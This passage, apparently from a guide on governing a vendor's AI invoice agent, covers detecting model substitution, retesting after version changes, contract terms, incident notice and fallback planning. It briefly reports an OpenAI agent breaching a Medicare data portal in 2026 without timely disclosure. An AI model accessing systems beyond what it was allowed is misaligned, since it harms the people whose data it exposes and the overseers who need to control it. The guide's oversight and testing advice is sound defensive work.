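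Detecting a partial switch is harder still. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, considers a host that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model. Two earlier tests never detected this with 200 requests after the researchers adjusted them to tolerate legitimate differences in settings. The new method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 situations and wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services less than 7% of the time. It never detected the switch in one situation, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. The method also requires a copy of the genuine model, which the laboratory in the invoice case does not release.

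The invoice company has access only to the vendor's product and cannot query the model directly. It can ask the vendor to run one of the lightweight checks and report any alarm, which would prompt a full run of the fixed cases. It should also track how often employees correct the agent. If the agent makes about 27 errors a month and reviewers catch 70% of them, there should be about 19 corrections. Forty in a month would suggest that the agent or the invoices have changed, while five could mean that the agent has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking.

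### Which changes end the approval

Hsu and colleagues attach an "invalidation list" to every assessment, stating in advance which changes would void it. The list usually includes a new domain of use, a more consequential kind of action, the loss of a critical control, new access or a new owner, and new ways for agents to delegate work to each other. It also includes any change to the model or its harness that can alter the behaviour tested. Other changes need only a partial retest, and some don't affect the assessment. Hsu and colleagues don't specify exactly which changes belong in each group.

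| Change | Effect on the approval | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version, or the same version at a new host | Ends it | Repeats the full test |
| New instructions about when to ask an employee | Ends it | Repeats the full test |
| A login that can now edit supplier records | Ends it | Removes the permission or makes a new decision |
| Nobody compares invoices with orders any more | Ends it | Restores the check and confirms that it blocks a mismatch |
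| Invoices from a newly acquired German business | Does not cover them | Employees handle them until a separate test |
| A new text-recognition service | Partial retest | Repeats the reading tests and asks who receives the scans |
| A connector update that affects only how it fetches orders | Partial retest | Repeats the matching and broken-tool cases |
| A new employee who approves proposals | Partial retest | Measures that employee's catch rate |
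| A higher subscription fee or a new sales contact | None | Notes it in the record |

The vendor will be tempted to describe most of its changes as minor. Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code also looked minor, and weeks of testing did not show otherwise. It is safer to require anyone who wants a partial retest to explain which results the change cannot affect, and why. If nobody can, the company should repeat the full test.

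The company will never learn of some changes, so the approval also needs an expiry date. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, an assessment lasts one month. They also suggest that an assessment should lapse after a set number of days unless somebody renews it using fresh information. The invoice company might require renewal every six months for permission to read, every three months for permission to propose, and every month for any later permission to pay. Each renewal would need a clean run of the fixed cases, an up-to-date inventory and the owner's signature.

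### A new model version for the invoice agent

Suppose the laboratory announces that it will retire the model, and the vendor plans to switch to its successor in 30 days. In a similar example from Hsu and colleagues, a new model version suspends a bank's assessment of its payment-exceptions agent until a retest. The invoice company's approval for the agent to add proposals to the queue also ends, but the company can keep using the agent to list proposals in a separate file, as it did before the connector was approved, and have employees process invoices from the originals.

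Much of the earlier evidence remains valid. The mailbox token still gives read-only access, the accounting login still cannot edit supplier records, and an employee can still revoke both, because these facts depend on the company's systems, not the model. The test results on reading, asking for help and stopping when a tool breaks need replacing. The reviewers' catch rate may still hold, but the new version may make mistakes that are harder to see.

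The retest takes less work than the original test because the company already has the correct answers. It runs the same 300 random invoices and 130 chosen cases on both versions and uses a computer to list the differences. It also adds 100 recent invoices that the vendor cannot have used to tune the product. Checking these takes about eight hours. Suppose the results are these:

| Test | Old version | New version |
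|---|---|---|
| 300 random invoices | 2 wrong | 1 wrong |
| 40 out-of-scope documents | All passed to an employee | All passed to an employee |
| 30 cases with a broken tool | No improper proposals | 2 proposals without a matching order |
| 60 forged notices | 3 accepted | 1 accepted |

The new version fails the floor for broken tools because it made two proposals without a matching order. A vendor could still honestly call it an improvement, since it reads better and resists more forgeries. The company should keep using the old version if it can, or leave the agent on the separate file until the vendor fixes the fault. The better result on forgeries doesn't change what the company should do, because an employee still phones each supplier about new bank details.

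If the vendor can run both versions side by side, the company could also compare them on a week of live invoices, about 950. If the versions disagree on 3%, an employee has about 29 invoices to examine. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since two versions from the same laboratory may share a mistake.

### Contract terms that supply evidence

The company can only do this if it hears about the new version in time and has access to it before the switch. Ward and Smith's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence And Operational Safeguards For AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) advises customers to ask whether they will receive advance notice, whether they can test a new version first, and what happens to the old one. The law firm recommends turning each finding from these checks into a contract term, so that a known performance weakness is addressed by a condition for accepting the product. The invoice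 company could write its floors into the contract this way. APRA's review of large financial institutions, described earlier, found that many lacked such terms.

| Term | What to specify | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | The model, instructions, settings and host, and how long each stays available | Whether its test results still apply |
| Notice of change | 30 days for planned changes, the same day for urgent security fixes | When to start a retest |
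| Access for testing | The new version in a test account, with the old one still running | How the two compare on its own invoices |
| Logs | The versions, settings and host behind every proposal, kept for an agreed period | Which invoices a fault affected |
| Incident notice | A deadline that runs from the first reasonable suspicion | Which credentials and payments to check |
| Audit rights | Access to change records and test results, including after an incident | Whether the vendor's answers are true |
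| Help with exit | Return of data and logs in a common format, then proof of deletion | Whether it can leave without losing its records |

A system can change even when its model version is fixed. Anthropic's faults in 2025 affected customers whose model name never changed. The vendor also cannot keep a model that the laboratory retires, or give 30 days' notice if the laboratory gives it only ten. The company should ask to see the laboratory's commitments before relying on the vendor's.

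A vendor that wants to keep its instructions secret can record a digital fingerprint of them in each log entry. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The company could then see, for example, that the instructions changed on 4 May without reading them.

Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI changes supplier due diligence for financial services firms, say experts* adds that customers will probably require automatic stops for agents that people supervise loosely or not at all. It also recommends reviewing the supplier's procedure for AI incidents separately from its general IT procedure. A typical IT procedure starts when a system goes down or an intruder gets in, so it wouldn't start if the invoice agent began misreading amounts.

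#### Late notice

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

An organisation that does not know about a breach cannot replace its credentials or look for further damage. If the invoice company were told three months late, it would already have processed about 12,000 more invoices, worth $36 million. The notice period should therefore start when the vendor has reason to suspect a problem, even if its first message is incomplete. It should also cover incidents at the laboratory and at subcontractors, starting when the vendor hears of them.

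A notification deadline cannot help while the vendor is unaware of the problem, as Anthropic was for much of August 2025. It also protects only the parties to the contract. If the invoice agent damaged a supplier's online portal, the supplier would depend on the company to tell it. The company needs its own list of whom to inform and who is responsible for informing them.

### Why payment for losses is not evidence of safety

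Contracts also settle who pays when something goes wrong. A liability cap limits what the vendor owes, an indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses, and insurance passes some losses to an insurer. None of these affects how often the agent misreads an invoice, even if the vendor raises its cap from $24,000 to $1 million.

A vendor's willingness to accept liability sometimes shows confidence in its product, but a small vendor with few assets risks little by promising a sum it could never pay. An insurance premium could be more informative if the insurer had tested the agent or had years of claims from similar ones. In that case the buyer should ask for the test results or claims figures, because the premium also reflects competition and the insurer's profit.

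Compensation may also arrive too late or go to the wrong party. A supplier that cannot pay its staff this week gains little if the company and its vendor reach a settlement next year. Pinsent Masons notes that regulated financial firms remain accountable for work they outsource, regardless of their contracts. And a company that claims under an indemnity usually has to show what caused the loss, which requires the same logs and incident reports that would have helped prevent it. The company should think carefully before trading access to those records for a higher liability cap.

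The company still needs these terms, because controls can fail. It should enter them in the authorisation record under the losses it can bear and leave them out of the evidence that the agent works.

### Losing the model overnight

A government can also force a vendor to withdraw a model, even if the vendor has promised continuous service. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

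An interruption of that length would cover about 13 working days, during which the invoice company would receive some 2,500 invoices worth $7.4 million. Processing them by hand would take more than 200 hours. The company could lose discounts and goodwill by paying late, so it will be tempted to accept whatever replacement the vendor offers first.

The most convenient replacement is another model behind the same product. Some products may switch automatically when their usual model fails, so the company should ask whether its vendor's product does this. For approval purposes, such a switch is an unannounced new model version. The company should have automatic switching turned off or test the substitute beforehand against the same minimum requirements. A substitute from a different laboratory is less likely to become unavailable at the same time as the original, but it may also behave less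 like it.

A fallback that the company can rely on requires at least the following:

- A second model that has passed the full test in its current version, or enough trained employees to do the work by hand.
- A copy of the incoming invoices, open proposals and supplier contacts that does not depend on the vendor.
- A named person who decides when to switch, and a deputy for holidays.
- An order of priority, so that small suppliers and invoices close to their due date come first.
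- A rehearsal in which employees work without the agent for a day and record how many invoices they finish.
- A run of the fixed cases before the original model resumes, because it may have changed while it was away.

Companies are most likely to skip the rehearsal. The estimate that two employees can process a day's 190 invoices holds only if they still remember how. If they finish only 120 a day, a 13-day interruption would leave about 900 invoices unpaid, and the company would have to train a third person or tell suppliers to expect delays.

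The same preparations help if the vendor fails, changes its business or gets a new owner. The law firm Ward and Smith considers all three common among AI companies, and it advises customers to settle whether they can retrieve their prompts as well as their data. To test whether it can leave the vendor, the invoice company could request a full export, choose one payment from the previous quarter, and try to trace it to the original email without opening the vendor's software. It should do this while the vendor still has engineers to fix an incomplete export.
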